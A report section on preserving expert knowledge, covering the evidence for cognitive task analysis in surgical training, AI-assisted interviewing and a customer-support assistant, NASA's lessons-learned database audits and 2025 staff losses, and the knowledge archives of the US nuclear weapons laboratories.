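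Interviewers can use a simulation to draw out what an expert knows. They give the expert a realistic problem and watch, or ask the expert to think aloud. This avoids relying on memory and lets the interviewer choose a fault that the expert has not met for years. A simulation can be as simple as a written case. In one of the studies that Swaby and colleagues reviewed, researchers described a patient with gallstones to clinicians and asked what they would decide. However, whoever writes the scenario has to know which details matter. If the real warning sign is a change in the sound of a pump and the simulator is silent, the expert cannot react to it, and the interviewer will not learn that it is important.

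### Do novices learn more?

The most general evidence that people can learn from a fuller account of an expert's work is a 2013 meta-analysis by Tofel-Grehl and Feldon, *Cognitive Task Analysis-Based Training*. It found that people trained with material based on cognitive task analysis (CTA) had an average advantage of 0.871 standard deviations (Hedges' g).

Hedges' g expresses the difference between two groups in units of how much individual scores usually vary:

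g = (average of the trained group − average of the comparison group) ÷ pooled standard deviation × small-sample correction

The standard deviation measures the spread of scores, and the pooled version combines the spread within the two groups. For example, in a trial of central venous catheterization, in which a doctor threads a tube into a large vein, trainees who had CTA-based teaching averaged 12.6 points for technique, and conventionally taught trainees averaged 7.5. The pooled standard deviation was about 1.78, so the difference of 5.1 points is 2.86 standard deviations. Small samples slightly exaggerate this ratio. Multiplying it by 0.968, the correction for 26 people, gives a g of 2.77.

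If scores follow a bell curve, a g of 0.871 means that the average person with CTA-based training did better than about 81 percent of the comparison group, a large effect by the usual standards of educational research. It doesn't mean that trainees learned 87 percent more, and it doesn't show whether either group met the standard a hospital or plant requires for working alone.

The effects in surgery look larger still. For surgical trainees, Edwards and colleagues calculated a combined advantage of 1.36 in knowledge of the procedure and 2.06 in technical performance, on a similar scale. The second figure would put the average CTA-trained trainee ahead of about 98 percent of the others. It comes from four trials with a total of 88 people, and one trial included some medical students. Its margin of error runs from 1.17 to 2.96, so the true average could be well below 2.06, but the data would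 be hard to reconcile with no effect at all.

The trials' results also varied more than chance would explain. The I² statistic, which estimates the share of this variation that reflects real differences between studies, was 60 percent for knowledge and 61 percent for the trainees' technique. It rose to 87 percent for technique when a trial with medical students was included. The advantage in technique ranged from 1.05 to 2.77 in the four trainee trials. In the student trial, the difference was slightly negative, at −0.39, but the margin of error included both no difference and a modest benefit.

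A second trial with medical students also found no advantage in technique. Edwards and colleagues suggest that learners need some surgical experience before they can use an expert's finer judgments. That is plausible, and it fits Polanyi's point about medical students and lists of symptoms. But neither trial with medical students described how its designers had extracted the experts' knowledge, while all five trials with a significant benefit in technique did. The students may have been too inexperienced, or the material may have been poor, and we cannot tell which from these trials.

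If prior experience determines how much people learn from expert interviews, an archive of them will help a mid-career engineer taking over a related job more than a graduate hired to replace a veteran. But after a gap in hiring, a plant has few mid-career engineers.

### What the trials compared, and when

"Conventional training" meant different things in different trials. In one, the comparison group studied a technical manual for an operation on the thigh bone, while the CTA group used an interactive multimedia tool on the web. The CTA group's better scores could have come from the experts' knowledge, the better medium or both. Edwards and colleagues point to another trial, in which a CTA-based study day and a CTA-based multimedia tool worked equally well, as a sign that the medium may not matter much. But everyone in that trial received the experts' knowledge, and no group used a plain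 manual. To separate the effects of content and medium, researchers would need to compare the CTA tool with ordinary textbook content in the same multimedia format.

Five of the studies also reported that learners knew more after CTA-based training than before it, without comparing them with anyone else. Nearly any competent teaching would produce that result.

The tests deserve some caution. Trainees answered multiple-choice questions, talked examiners through the procedure or performed it, mostly on simulators and models. If examiners took their checklist from the same analysis that produced the course, the CTA group had studied for the test. Edwards and colleagues found that only one study earned full marks for showing that its test was valid. They also had some concern about bias in all the trials, mainly because the tr

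ials' plans were not available to compare with the reported results. Two of the reviewers, Logishetty and Cobb, had run one of the trials.

Only the catheter trial reported results for patients. There were no complications in the CTA group, which had 12 trainees, and two in the other group, which had 14. If two complications occurred at random with different trainees, both would fall in the larger group more than a quarter of the time. The result is encouraging but too weak to support a safety case.

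The article doesn't give the interval between training and testing, so it is unclear how long the benefit lasts. Surgeons can use what they have learned within days, but a retired specialist's successor at a nuclear plant may not need a particular piece of advice until six years later. A trial that tested people the same afternoon would provide little evidence about such a case. For a retention program, a second test after a year would be more useful than another large effect measured immediately after training.

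The surgical trials reach the third row of the evidence scale at the start of this report, because people learned from the record and some could perform the task in a controlled setting. But the trials tested records as a supplement to normal training, for operations that many living surgeons could demonstrate, so they didn't show whether a record could replace an expert who had left.

Comparing interviews with a good teacher is arguably too strict, because once the last specialist has gone, an interview record only has to be more useful than the manual and guesswork. This is a strong argument for interviewing people who are leaving next month. It is weaker when the expert has two years left, because the organization could then have a successor work beside them, and the surgical trials did not compare CTA with a long period of working together. Edwards and colleagues recommend CTA as a supplement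 to training in the operating room. Interviews and apprenticeships can also support each other, since a successor who has sat in on the interview knows which decisions to look out for.

### Interviews and assistants run by AI

Language models could make CTA much less expensive. The CDM questions follow a fixed order, and a model can ask them at any hour, transcribe the answers and draft the timeline. Noticing when an answer leaves something out, like the unexplained minute on the overpass, is harder. Unlike a human interviewer who doesn't know the trade, a model has been trained on textbooks, so it may fill a gap in the expert's account with a standard step that the expert never takes, and the finished record will look complete.

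Researchers could use the cricothyrotomy study's design to compare a model with a trained analyst. Each would interview different experts, and the researchers would count how many steps on an independent master list each interviewer obtained, and how many steps in each record no expert had mentioned. If the model did nearly as well as the analyst, an employer could afford to interview hundreds of people instead of a few dozen, including many who are now left out because their risk scores are low.

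Other AI tools learn from the work itself rather than from interviews. The best-known evidence is *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, Quarterly Journal of Economics, 2025), which studied 5,172 customer-support agents at a company introducing an assistant based on a language model. The assistant had learned from records of past conversations, including which agents performed best, and it suggested replies during customer chats. Agents with the assistant resolved 15 percent more issues per hour on average.

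The gains went mainly to the less experienced and less skilled agents, who became both faster and better. The most experienced and skilled agents sped up only a little, and the quality of their work fell slightly. One would expect this if the tool was passing on the habits of the best agents, who had little to learn from it. Nobody had to ask those agents how they worked, so the tool could capture steps they would have forgotten to mention, at least where those steps showed in the text.

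The company's software outages were a partial test of whether the agents had learned anything themselves. When the assistant was down, agents who had been using it still worked faster than they had before they got it, especially those who had followed its suggestions more closely. Some of the gain therefore came from the agents' own improved skill. The outages were a fairer test than most training programs face, because they came without warning and the work was real. But they were only interruptions, and can't show how the agents would have coped after a year without the tool, or whether people who were already skilled would lose practice by relying on it.

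Expertise is also unusually easy to copy in a call center, because agents produce a huge number of written conversations about similar problems and the company can soon tell which ones ended well. Viktor may deal with a serious turbine fault once a year, partly by listening, and write only "adjusted and returned to service" in the work order. An assistant trained on his records would have very little to imitate. Someone still has to ask people like him about the faults they fix, preferably with a successor in the room.

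## Do NASA engineers use the lessons-learned database?

In the surgical trials, teachers gave trainees the experts' knowledge, but engineers usually have to look for such knowledge themselves and may not know it exists. NASA built a searchable database to help engineers find it, and auditors have twice asked NASA managers whether they used the database.

NASA's Lessons Learned Information System (LLIS) began on paper in 1992 and went online in 1994, according to a 2012 audit by the agency's Office of Inspector General, *Review of NASA's Lessons Learned Information System*. By early 2002 the database held more than 900 lessons from past projects, on subjects from program management to the technical causes of failures.

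### How a lesson gets in, and how a manager finds it

One lesson came from Landsat 7, an Earth-observation satellite. Its engineers tested the solar array early in development and found problems that could have delayed the program and raised its cost. The lesson for other projects was that parts that unfold in space should be tested as early as possible.

Under the rules NASA adopted in 2005, a lesson like this went through five steps:

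1. An engineer submitted it through an internal website, or a lessons-learned committee at one of NASA's ten centers identified it.
2. The committee checked it with a specialist if necessary, added a recommendation and wrote it up in a standard format.
3. The center's data manager cleared it with the staff responsible for export controls, patents, legal questions and public affairs.
4. A data manager at headquarters reviewed it.
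5. A curator made a final quality check and uploaded it.

The third step was understandable because the public could also read LLIS. But engineers writing about a mistake knew that lawyers and press officers would see their account before any colleague did.

The committees were also supposed to get recommendations into their center's engineering standards and training. An engineer who follows a standard benefits from the lesson behind it without opening the database.

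From 2005, project managers could search LLIS together with other NASA collections through an internal site called the NASA Engineering Network. To find a lesson directly, they still had to guess which words would bring it up. Someone building an antenna that unfolds might not think to search for lessons about solar arrays, which often unfold too. Tito Bonano makes that kind of connection for his colleagues at Sandia, but a search engine of the time could only match the words a user typed.

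### The survey after the Mars losses

NASA lost two Mars missions in the second half of 1999. The Mars Climate Orbiter burned up in the atmosphere because its navigation software used English units instead of metric ones. The Mars Polar Lander disappeared while landing, along with two small probes. The orbiter and lander had cost $188 million to develop, and investigators suspected that NASA was repeating old mistakes.

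Telemetry, the data a spacecraft sends back about its own condition, was one example. NASA had learned from the failure of Mars Observer, a 1992 mission, that a spacecraft should keep transmitting during critical events, but the Polar Lander's design made this impossible during its descent. A review board could therefore conclude only that false signals from the unfolding legs had probably led the software to shut off the engines too early. Telemetry would have helped NASA find out what had gone wrong, though it would not have saved the lander.

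The lander's designers may have known the lesson and left the equipment off anyway, which weakens the case as evidence for a better database. NASA was then telling its projects to be "faster, better, cheaper", and investigators blamed tight budgets and schedules for the losses.

Congress asked its audit agency, then called the General Accounting Office (GAO), to find out whether NASA was applying past lessons. In June and July 2001, GAO surveyed all 192 of the agency's program and project managers, and 115 replied. GAO's *Survey of NASA's Lessons Learned Process* (2001) gives these results:

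- 27 percent had not heard of LLIS before the survey.
- 45 percent said that their program or project had searched it at least once in the past two years. Another 22 percent said that it had not, and 29 percent did not know.
- 17.5 percent had applied a lesson they found there.
- 23 percent had submitted a lesson in the past two years, 43 percent had not, and 30 percent did not know.

Quite a few projects searched the system, but many of them seem to have found nothing they could use. The actual figures for searching and submitting lessons could be higher, since some managers answered "do not know" and their staff may have done either without telling them.

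The full audit, GAO's *NASA* (2002), explains why searches turned up so little of use. Managers complained of having to pick a few "jewels" out of a mass of irrelevant entries, and 53 percent said that lessons were useful less than a quarter of the time. One official said it took about two weeks to go through the database, or roughly five minutes a lesson. Some projects did this anyway, including one that sorted all the lessons by technical discipline and had a team of specialists check each group.

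Once a lesson was in LLIS, nobody checked whether it was still correct or relevant. The database could therefore list warnings about components NASA no longer used alongside warnings that could prevent a mission failure. NASA counted visits and searches but not how often projects applied a lesson, so its figures did not show whether people learned from the lessons.

Managers said they learned mainly from engineering reviews, project briefings and informal talks with colleagues. This makes sense, because a reviewer who knows the project can pick out the lesson that applies to it, and the team can ask questions. When GAO asked how NASA could improve, the managers' first choice was mentoring.

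GAO objected that these methods don't spread lessons systematically across the agency, and that nobody checks what colleagues tell each other. The survey supported the first point, since managers knew much less about lessons from other centers than about those from their own. LLIS was supposed to close that gap, so the managers' preference for colleagues shows that the database worked badly for them. Even so, they may have missed things that people elsewhere in NASA knew.

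Some lessons never reached the system because people were afraid to submit them. One manager told GAO, "People are never rewarded for telling about how they screwed-up." Others said they had no time, and a better search engine would not have helped with either problem.

GAO cited Ford as a company whose employees did use such a database. Every Ford plant had to raise its productivity by 5 percent a year, so managers had a reason to look for ideas. Experts had checked the entries, and Ford rewarded employees whose lessons the company adopted. But car plants have a lot in common, so a method that saves time in one will often work in another. A manager building a one-of-a-kind spacecraft has less reason to expect that a lesson from another project will apply.

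NASA broadly agreed with GAO's seven recommendations, which included an agency-wide lessons-learned manager, better search, incentives to share lessons and more mentoring. It then improved the search function and let people submit lessons in more formats. A team of 38 employees drafted a strategic plan for knowledge management in 2002, but NASA never finalized it.

### Ten years later

The Inspector General's staff surveyed the managers of 32 space and science projects that NASA launched between January 2005 and May 2011, and received answers for 28. The results can be compared with GAO's, although the two surveys asked different questions of different groups.

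| | GAO's 2001 survey | Inspector General's 2012 audit |
|---|---|---|
| Who answered | 115 of 192 program and project managers | 28 managers of launched projects |
| Searched or used LLIS | 45% in the past two years | 57% (16 managers) during their project |
| Got something from it | 17.5% had applied a lesson | 21% (6 managers) called it useful |
| Contributed | 23% in the past two years | 43% (12 managers) |

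In both surveys, about a fifth of managers reported a benefit. The other ten users in the later survey said that LLIS had not helped them manage their projects. One of them had found nothing useful but could say that the project had "checked this box". Only 10 of the 28 managers knew of the requirement to contribute lessons, and some of them admitted ignoring it.

The contribution rate may also overstate what was normal at NASA. Eleven of the 28 managers worked at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), the only center that contributed steadily. From 2006 to 2009, the whole agency added 84 lessons, 47 of them from JPL. In 2010 it added 94, but 78 of those were about the space shuttle and came from the Kennedy Space Center. The Johnson Space Center, which manages the Orion crew capsule, contributed six lessons in six years.

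Only JPL and the Glenn Research Center in Ohio fully followed the 2005 rules. Of the ten centers, five did not use a committee to develop lessons, and six did not link lessons to their engineering standards, which left fewer ways for lessons to reach engineers who never searched LLIS. Following the rules didn't guarantee many lessons, since Glenn contributed only five between 2008 and 2010, while JPL contributed 35.

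According to the audit, JPL received $70,000 for LLIS work over those three years, or $2,000 per lesson, while Glenn received about $470,000, or $94,000 per lesson. The gap is misleading because Glenn's money also paid for agency-wide knowledge-sharing work, and JPL added its own funds to what headquarters provided. The number of lessons also doesn't measure their quality. The figures do suggest that headquarters could not get more lessons simply by giving a center more money.

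Across NASA, LLIS activities cost $782,000 in fiscal year 2011. Most centers received less than the cost of one full-time employee. In 2002, GAO put the cost of operating the system at $50,000 to $100,000 a year, but that probably left out much of the centers' work included in the 2011 figure.

### Why managers stayed away

The NASA Office of Inspector General put much of the blame on changing rules. NASA's 2002 and 2005 rules required managers to provide lessons throughout a project. From 2007, NASA asked for them only when the project closed, by which time the manager who had made the early decisions might have left long before. The Chief Engineer, who was responsible for LLIS, tried to correct this in 2009 with a letter urging teams to hold a workshop right after finishing a major piece of work. He later acknowledged that the letter had made no measurable difference. His office had also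 checked the centers' compliance only once since 2005.

The managers' explanations were more practical. They found LLIS outdated and hard to use, and thought lessons from very different projects did not apply to theirs. One pointed out that nobody pays a project to record lessons, and that NASA breaks up the team soon after launch to save money and staff other missions. If the lack of money and time is the main obstacle, a stricter rule would mostly produce hurried entries. Budgeting a few weeks for the team to record lessons before it breaks up would probably work better.

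Some managers who contributed nothing to the database had still passed on what they learned. One said his project applied its lessons directly to the next satellite in the series. This is arguably the best outcome in the audit, yet the survey counts it as a failure to contribute. Another project documented its work in technical reports, and a third presented its experience at NASA's forums and its annual project management conference.

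The Chief Engineer accepted the auditors' recommendations but defended the system. He called LLIS one of several tools for capturing knowledge, along with training courses, a magazine and the forums. He admitted that the benefits were hard to quantify. Based on monthly usage figures, he judged the system worth the roughly $750,000 a year it cost, but the Inspector General remained skeptical.

The usage figures and the audits may describe different users, since the figures count anyone who opens the system, while both audits surveyed only managers. A thermal engineer might have consulted LLIS every month without the project manager knowing. The audits therefore show that most managers got little from the database, but not how much their engineers used it. The Chief Engineer's figures don't show that either, because they have the same weakness as Sandia's count of visits to its archive.

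His argument about cost is harder to dismiss. The Polar Lander alone cost $113 million to develop, enough to run LLIS for more than 140 years at the 2011 rate, ignoring inflation. The database would pay for itself if it prevented one such loss in a century. But the same calculation would justify almost any inexpensive safety measure, including ones that don't work, and the money spent on LLIS could have paid experienced engineers to spend time with new ones.

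In February 2012, a month before the audit came out, the Chief Engineer's office announced that it would replace NASA's annual project management conference with options such as virtual seminars. The conference was one of the alternatives to the database, and about a fifth of NASA's managers attended it. The office also promised to appoint a chief knowledge officer, write a full knowledge strategy and revise the lessons-learned rules by March 2013.

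### What low use means for missions

Missions don't necessarily suffer when few managers use LLIS. A lesson can also reach a project through a standard, a training course, a design review or a colleague who worked on the earlier mission. All 28 projects in the 2012 audit had reached launch, including the 12 whose managers never used the database, but this is weak evidence that ignoring it does no harm. The audit left out projects that NASA had canceled before launch, and it didn't compare the performance of missions whose managers used the database with those whose managers didn't.

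Failures are more informative than counts of searches and submissions, which don't show whether a lesson was missing, unseen or rejected. After each failure, investigators could search LLIS as it stood when the team was designing the spacecraft. If they found no relevant lesson, NASA had either failed to record what it knew or met a new problem. If the lesson was there but the team had never seen it, the search system or the team's habits were at fault. If the team had read the lesson and decided against it, as may have happened with the Polar Lander's telemetry, investigators would need to look at the budget or the people who approved the design.

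### The departures of 2025

LLIS had its faults, but NASA engineers could always ask thousands of colleagues as well. Many of those colleagues left in 2025, after a presidential directive to shrink the federal workforce. *NASA* (2026), the yearly assessment of the agency's largest projects by GAO (now the Government Accountability Office), reports that NASA had lost more than 4,000 civil servants, nearly 22 percent of the total, by January 2026.

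NASA offered early retirement, payments of up to $25,000 and a deferred resignation program that let people go on paid leave until their departure date. Some experts were therefore on leave during months when they could have been training a successor, although a hiring freeze meant that many would have had no successor to train.

Civil service staffing fell by 34 percent in Maryland, home of the Goddard Space Flight Center, which manages nine of NASA's 36 major projects, and by 17 percent in Alabama, where the Marshall Space Flight Center develops rockets. JPL, whose staff are not civil servants, laid off about 10 percent of its workforce in October 2025, after earlier cuts in 2024.

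Goddard also closed its library. Copies of most published books and journals will exist elsewhere, but internal reports may be harder to replace. Those reports can matter decades later if engineers return to an old design, as they did with Apollo's F-1 engine. The departures probably did more harm in the short run, because the people who left were the ones who knew which report to look for.

Staff on 25 of the 36 major projects told GAO that the reductions had affected their projects. In most cases, the remaining staff took over the work of those who had left. DAVINCI, a mission to Venus that Goddard manages, lost leaders in engineering and program management and could not replace them that year. To stay on schedule, it scaled back work meant to reduce technical risks. New funding in 2026 let it return to the staffing it needed, although a full team of newcomers may know less than the team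 it replaces.

Most projects nevertheless reported being on schedule and within budget. Of the 18 in development, the phase in which NASA builds and tests hardware, two reported new delays totaling two months, and three reported new overruns totaling $501 million. The year before, four of 18 had overruns and three had delays, according to GAO's *NASA* (2025). Nearly all the $501 million came from the Orion crew capsule and an upgrade to the rocket that launches it. Orion's overrun resulted from a delay that GAO had already reported in 2025, and the rocket's resulted from late components, so the departures do not seem to have been the main cause of either.

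In April 2026, NASA also flew astronauts around the Moon in Orion, a very demanding mission, even though it had just lost more than a fifth of its civil servants. NOTUS's *Staffing Cuts Are Threatening NASA’s Plan to Land on the Moon* reports that NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, praised employees for adjusting "in creative ways" to the loss of their colleagues.

But the people who left had helped to design and build that spacecraft, and it is too early to judge how NASA will manage without them on the next one. Most of the cost and schedule data date from January 2026, the month the last participants in the resignation program left. The data also cover only half of the major projects. Nearly all the others, including DAVINCI, are still being planned and have no official budget or schedule to measure overruns against. Of the 18 projects in development, six are connected with the Moon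 program, and NASA was reviewing the estimates for five of those. NASA's personnel officials told GAO that the agency had not yet felt the full effect of the reductions.

Vacancies in critical positions contributed to a one-year delay in Psyche, NASA's mission to a metal-rich asteroid. It launched in October 2023, after NASA had added about $132 million to its development costs. Psyche's problems also helped push back another mission, to Venus, by at least three years. Similar vacancies on a project now being planned might not show up in GAO's figures until late in the decade.

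NASA began trying to rebuild in February 2026, when Isaacman ordered the centers to identify missing expertise, bring core work back from contractors and speed up hiring. A recruitment program called NASA Force offers two-year appointments, which the agency can make permanent. By the IAEA's scale, the hardest jobs to fill take three to five years to learn, so recruits for those jobs would have to stay well beyond the first term. Funding is also uncertain, because the president's 2027 budget request would cut NASA's budget by 23 percent, though Congress largely rejected a similar request the year before.

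Isaacman's order also tells the centers to develop training and mentoring to pass knowledge from one generation of engineers to the next. Managers had asked for more mentoring in 2001, and one of them warned GAO that it would work only if NASA had enough experienced people and gave them time to do it.

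## What did the US nuclear weapons laboratories record and teach?

In the 1990s, the US nuclear weapons laboratories began to run short of experienced people with time to mentor newcomers. The laboratories had also lost their best way to check whether a newcomer had learned the job, because the United States stopped testing nuclear weapons in 1992.

Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore design the nuclear explosive, and Sandia designs the parts that turn it into a usable weapon. Four plants make, assemble and dismantle the weapons, and the underground tests took place at a site in Nevada.

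### Why the end of testing mattered

Weapons designers predicted how much energy a device would release, and an underground nuclear test showed whether they were right. The Commission on Maintaining United States Nuclear Weapons Expertise (1999), usually called the Chiles Commission after its chairman, Admiral H. G. Chiles, described a nuclear test as the key sign that someone had trained successfully as a designer. Confidence in the weapons had always rested partly on other experiments and on calculation, but neither gave as definite an answer as a nuclear test.

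Since the last US nuclear test in 1992, the laboratories have relied on computer models, experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion, and expert judgment. People who had seen nuclear tests confirm or contradict their predictions therefore became more valuable, just as the laboratories were losing them. Between 1993 and 1996, Los Alamos hired about 115 scientists and engineers for its weapons divisions, while more than 400 left. Y-12, a plant in Tennessee, hired 60 people for its weapons program and lost more than 1,200. A designer who was 30 at the time of the last test would now be about 64.

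With no new weapons to design, young engineers would have to maintain systems without ever having developed one. Technicians would go long periods without using some repair techniques, because parts wear out at very different rates.

Safety was also a concern because the plants still had to take old weapons apart. In December 1993 the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, a federal oversight body, recommended that the Department of Energy maintain access to its weapons experts. The board wanted the plants and laboratories to record what those experts knew about handling weapons safely but had never written down. It closed the recommendation in April 1999, according to the list of correspondence in the Department of Energy's *Rec. 93-6 Maintaining Access to Nuclear Weapons Expertise*.

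### Sandia's Knowledge Preservation Project

Sandia began the first large, formal program of filmed interviews in the summer of 1994, according to the American Institute of Physics' *Physics Today Describes Effort to Save Craft of Nuclear Weaponry* (1994). Two Sandia weapons engineers, Keith Johnstone and John Taylor, conceived the program. Sandia already had plenty of drawings, reports and manuals, but Johnstone wanted to know why designers had made their choices, what had failed, and what might have worked with better technology.

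After about two years, the project had some 350 hours of taped interviews with about 50 people and had identified another 150 to interview, according to Sandia National Laboratories' *Innovative Data Retrieval Technology Helps Labs Preserve Weapons Technology Knowledge*. Managers helped choose interviewees, and retirees could volunteer through a questionnaire.

Johnstone usually moderated the sessions, which he scheduled in two-hour blocks, and filmed each specialist with one or two colleagues. Some specialists recorded up to 20 hours. Occasionally, eight or nine speakers discussed a whole weapon or technology in front of an audience.

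Having colleagues in the room probably reduced the kind of omissions researchers found in interviews with surgeons. A puzzled beginner would also have helped, since longtime colleagues may take the same things for granted.

James Borders, an information specialist at Sandia, devised a search system called RePAV so that users could find one remark without watching 20 hours of video. Staff transcribed each interview and linked the transcript to a time code on the video. When a user typed a keyword, such as "connector", the software found it in the transcript and opened the video where the speaker said it. Like NASA's lessons-learned database, though, the system matched words, so it would miss a speaker who called the part by a nickname.

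By 1998 Sandia had recorded 132 discussions on more than 870 tapes and had spent about $4.5 million, according to the Department of Energy Inspector General's *The U.S. Department of Energy's Efforts to Preserve the Knowledge Base* (1998). That is about $34,000 per discussion, though the spending included early work on putting the video on engineers' computers. The National Nuclear Security Administration (2005), the part of the Energy Department that now runs the weapons complex, told the safety board that the recordings totaled about 2,000 hours by 2000.

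At first, the interviews covered retirees' whole careers. Later, panels of retirees and current staff each discussed a single topic, and eventually the project interviewed mainly current staff about their work. After 2000 it concentrated on transcribing the interviews and recovering them from decaying magnetic tape. The resulting database is on Sandia's classified network, where employees can search it only if their work requires it.

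Sandia promised the people it interviewed that a new generation would use the tapes. The published figures cover hours, tapes and costs, but not how many engineers watched the tapes or what they learned. One way to find out would be to count how often investigators consulted the tapes after inspectors found a defect in a stockpiled weapon.

### Would it be better to forget?

The world might be safer if knowledge of how to design nuclear weapons died with the designers. If much of that knowledge is tacit, a country that stopped testing and let its designers retire would slowly lose the ability to create new weapons, and no later government could quickly regain it.

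When the American Institute of Physics asked why anyone should record such lethal knowledge, Johnstone replied that he was not suggesting that anyone use it again. Other people would decide whether to draw on it or bury it, he said, "but at least they'll have the opportunity." A government can destroy an archive but cannot recover what nobody recorded. Even so, making the record largely settles the question, because governments seldom destroy an archive they have paid for, and someone could steal it.

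A stronger argument for the project is that the weapons still existed. Technicians had to inspect, repair and dismantle them, and forgetting how they worked would have made those jobs more dangerous without reducing the number of warheads. Johnstone also hoped that knowledge of old designs would help the United States recognize another country's attempt to build a simple weapon. The same knowledge could help someone build such a weapon, which is a good reason to keep the archive secret.

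These arguments support some parts of the archive better than others. Even a government that wanted to abolish nuclear weapons would need to know how to take them apart. It would have much less use for the abandoned design ideas, which the project also collected in case new technology made them practical.

### Uneven efforts at the other sites

Other sites did much less filming. By 1998 Los Alamos had filmed about 24 panel discussions for roughly $400,000, and Livermore had about 200 hours of interviews. The Department of Energy Inspector General found that nobody at headquarters was responsible for coordinating these efforts or deciding what the sites should record first. A working group was developing common standards for indexing and storage but could not make the sites follow them or pay for the work.

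Pantex, the Texas plant that assembles and dismantles the weapons, tried recording interviews on video but continued them on paper because officials thought video added nothing of value. The plant was rewriting its procedures for working on each type of weapon and needed the interviews to learn about past hazards. Written notes probably serve that purpose better than video, though video may suit an engineer who wants to follow a designer's reasoning.

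Y-12's program lapsed when money ran short. By September 1997 its staff had listed 296 employees with critical knowledge and interviewed 130, but the other 166 interviews did not take place. The board still closed its recommendation in 1999. By early 2005, 50 of the 296 had retired and nobody had updated the list. Of those retirees, 33 were still available as subcontractors, but the National Nuclear Security Administration did not report how many of the other 17 had been interviewed. Y-12 resumed interviewing in November 2004, three weeks after the board wrote to ask whether the department was keeping its commitments.

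Even so, Y-12, like Pantex, put some of its material to practical use. It drew on the interviews to write procedures and showed trainees older tapes of its quality evaluations.

The Kansas City plant recorded processes rather than careers. Managers ranked the processes by urgency. To decide which steps to show, engineer Michelle Maurer and her colleagues examined how each process could fail. They combined video, diagrams and process maps with narration, and used animation for work too small to film. Route Fifty reports that new employees benefited most from these "snapshots", which they could study on the plant's network while they waited for a security clearance.

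By 2004 about 25 processes were online and about 80 were on the list. Maurer had no staff of her own for the project and documented about eight processes a year. At that rate the list would have taken her about ten years, and some of the experts would presumably have retired before she reached them.

### Newer archives

Los Alamos formed a team to record its experts about eight years ago. The team has since made more than 100 videos, many with people close to retirement (Gibson, 2026, *Transforming learning*). Its leader, Trinity Overmyer, acknowledges that videos cannot teach some skills. In *You can't download a brain* (Gibson, 2023), she describes a machinist who, after 40 years, can judge a part by its smell and the look of the sparks. She says learning to do that takes hands-on work with other people.

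Another Los Alamos team collects existing documents and videos into courses. It assembled an online package with short tests for engineers joining the W93 program, which is developing the first new US warhead in nearly 30 years. The team estimates that the package saves each newcomer 55 hours of searching. This is the team's own estimate, and it measures time saved rather than how much newcomers learned.

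W93 engineers also record the reasons for their decisions as they make them, so that their successors won't have to rely on retirees' memories decades later. The engineers still have to guess which decisions will puzzle those successors.

Sandia's program for nuclear waste specialists addressed a lack of project experience. The United States has had no active project to dispose of high-level waste since 2010, and more than three quarters of the staff have little or no experience of working on one, according to Meacham (2022), in *Nuclear Energy Fuel Cycle (NEFC) Knowledge Management Project*. The program first asked new, mid-career and senior staff what they needed to know and how they liked to learn. Experts then gave talks at multi-day workshops and covered the harder topics in half-day sessions.

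Each recording in the archive comes with a transcript, slides, references and a discussion board. Staff label the material with a standard vocabulary, so a search can find a talk even if the speaker used a different word. This corrects a weakness of the 1990s system. Starting with the learners' questions should also make the talks more useful. Newcomers can use the discussion board to ask an expert questions, at least until the expert leaves. In *Retaining knowledge of nuclear waste management*, Sandia reports about 2,000 visits to the archive a month on average.

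In 2017 Sandia, Los Alamos, Oak Ridge and Pacific Northwest studied the loss of specialists in safeguards, the inspections and measurements that check whether countries are diverting nuclear material to weapons. Haddal, Jones and colleagues warned in *Safeguards Knowledge Management & Retention at U.S. National Laboratories* that staff often received critical knowledge only if they knew whom to ask and what to ask about.

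Their figure of 81 percent leaving by 2024 is ambiguous. In one passage it refers to specialists aged 45 and over, and in another to the entire 2009 safeguards workforce. The second version adds the 41 percent who were 55 or older to the 40 percent who were between 45 and 55. It therefore seems to assume that everyone over 45 would leave within 15 years, although the youngest would be only 60.

The study led to a method for ranking safeguards skills by risk, a tool for planning recruitment and a proposed strategy for the laboratories. These could help managers decide what to record and whom to hire, but they are not evidence that anyone passed on knowledge.

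### Teaching in person

For half a century, the weapons complex trained its people mainly through mentoring and on-the-job practice. Some skills took five years or more to learn. Los Alamos physicist Leslie Sherrill estimates that weapons design physics takes 5 to 10 years.

In October 1996, Los Alamos added a formal course called the Theoretical Institute for Thermonuclear and Nuclear Studies (TITANS). It now lasts three years and takes 10 to 15 students from the divisions that design weapons and write the computer models. They spend up to 20 hours a week on it, which could total nearly 3,000 hours. Gibson doesn't say how many people have graduated, but consecutive classes of that size since 1996 would have produced about 100 to 150 graduates.

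The laboratory's general orientation course has reached far more people, about 4,000 since 2019. It consists of two online sessions and three half-days in a classroom, which is enough time to explain what the laboratory does but not to train a designer.

Sandia's Weapon Intern Program started in October 1998 with 12 people. The Chiles Commission described it as a two-year course giving new employees a broad view of the weapons program. By 2005 it was a one-year program combining work and study. Sandia also collects parts of old weapons for teaching, and the program's students can examine them. John Whitley, a Sandia manager, says in *Hardware from old nuclear weapons systems becomes valuable teaching resource* (2015) that handling the parts often teaches people more than studying drawings and reports alone.

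At Livermore, many of the people teaching weapons courses had worked on the original designs, and some came out of retirement to teach. The laboratory filmed the classes and put several hundred videos online. Filming classes is an efficient way to build an archive because the experts are already explaining the subject to beginners. New employees at Y-12 spent their first six months paired with senior workers while rotating among several jobs.

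All these schemes need enough teachers. The Chiles Commission worried that experienced staff would be too few, or too busy, once hiring picked up. Los Alamos hired 3,353 people in 2021 and 2022, while 646 retired. Not all of them worked on weapons, but with about five newcomers for every retiree, the people about to leave could not mentor each newcomer one-to-one. The laboratory made videos partly so that one expert could help many newcomers at once.

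Crews at the Nevada site kept some skills in use through exercises. They practiced drilling into the ground to recover samples, as they would after a nuclear test. For an experiment called Unicorn, which involved no nuclear explosion, they lowered equipment down a shaft with a heavy crane, sealed the hole and ran the control room. This let people who had never taken part in a nuclear test do much of the work that surrounds one, but they could not find out whether a new design would explode as predicted.

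### What the programs can show

The programs' results correspond to the four kinds of evidence described at the start of this report.

| Program | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Sandia's weapons tapes | Recording |
| Interviews at Pantex and Y-12 | Recording, and use in writing procedures; Y-12 also used tapes in training |
| Kansas City's snapshots | Recording, and reported use by new employees |
| Los Alamos's expert videos | Recording |
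| Los Alamos's W93 package | Use, with an estimate of time saved |
| Sandia's nuclear waste archive | Recording, and use counted in monthly visits |
| The 2017 safeguards study | None of the four; it produced plans |
| TITANS and Sandia's intern program | Attendance, which does not establish learning |
| Nevada's exercises | Performance of parts of the job |

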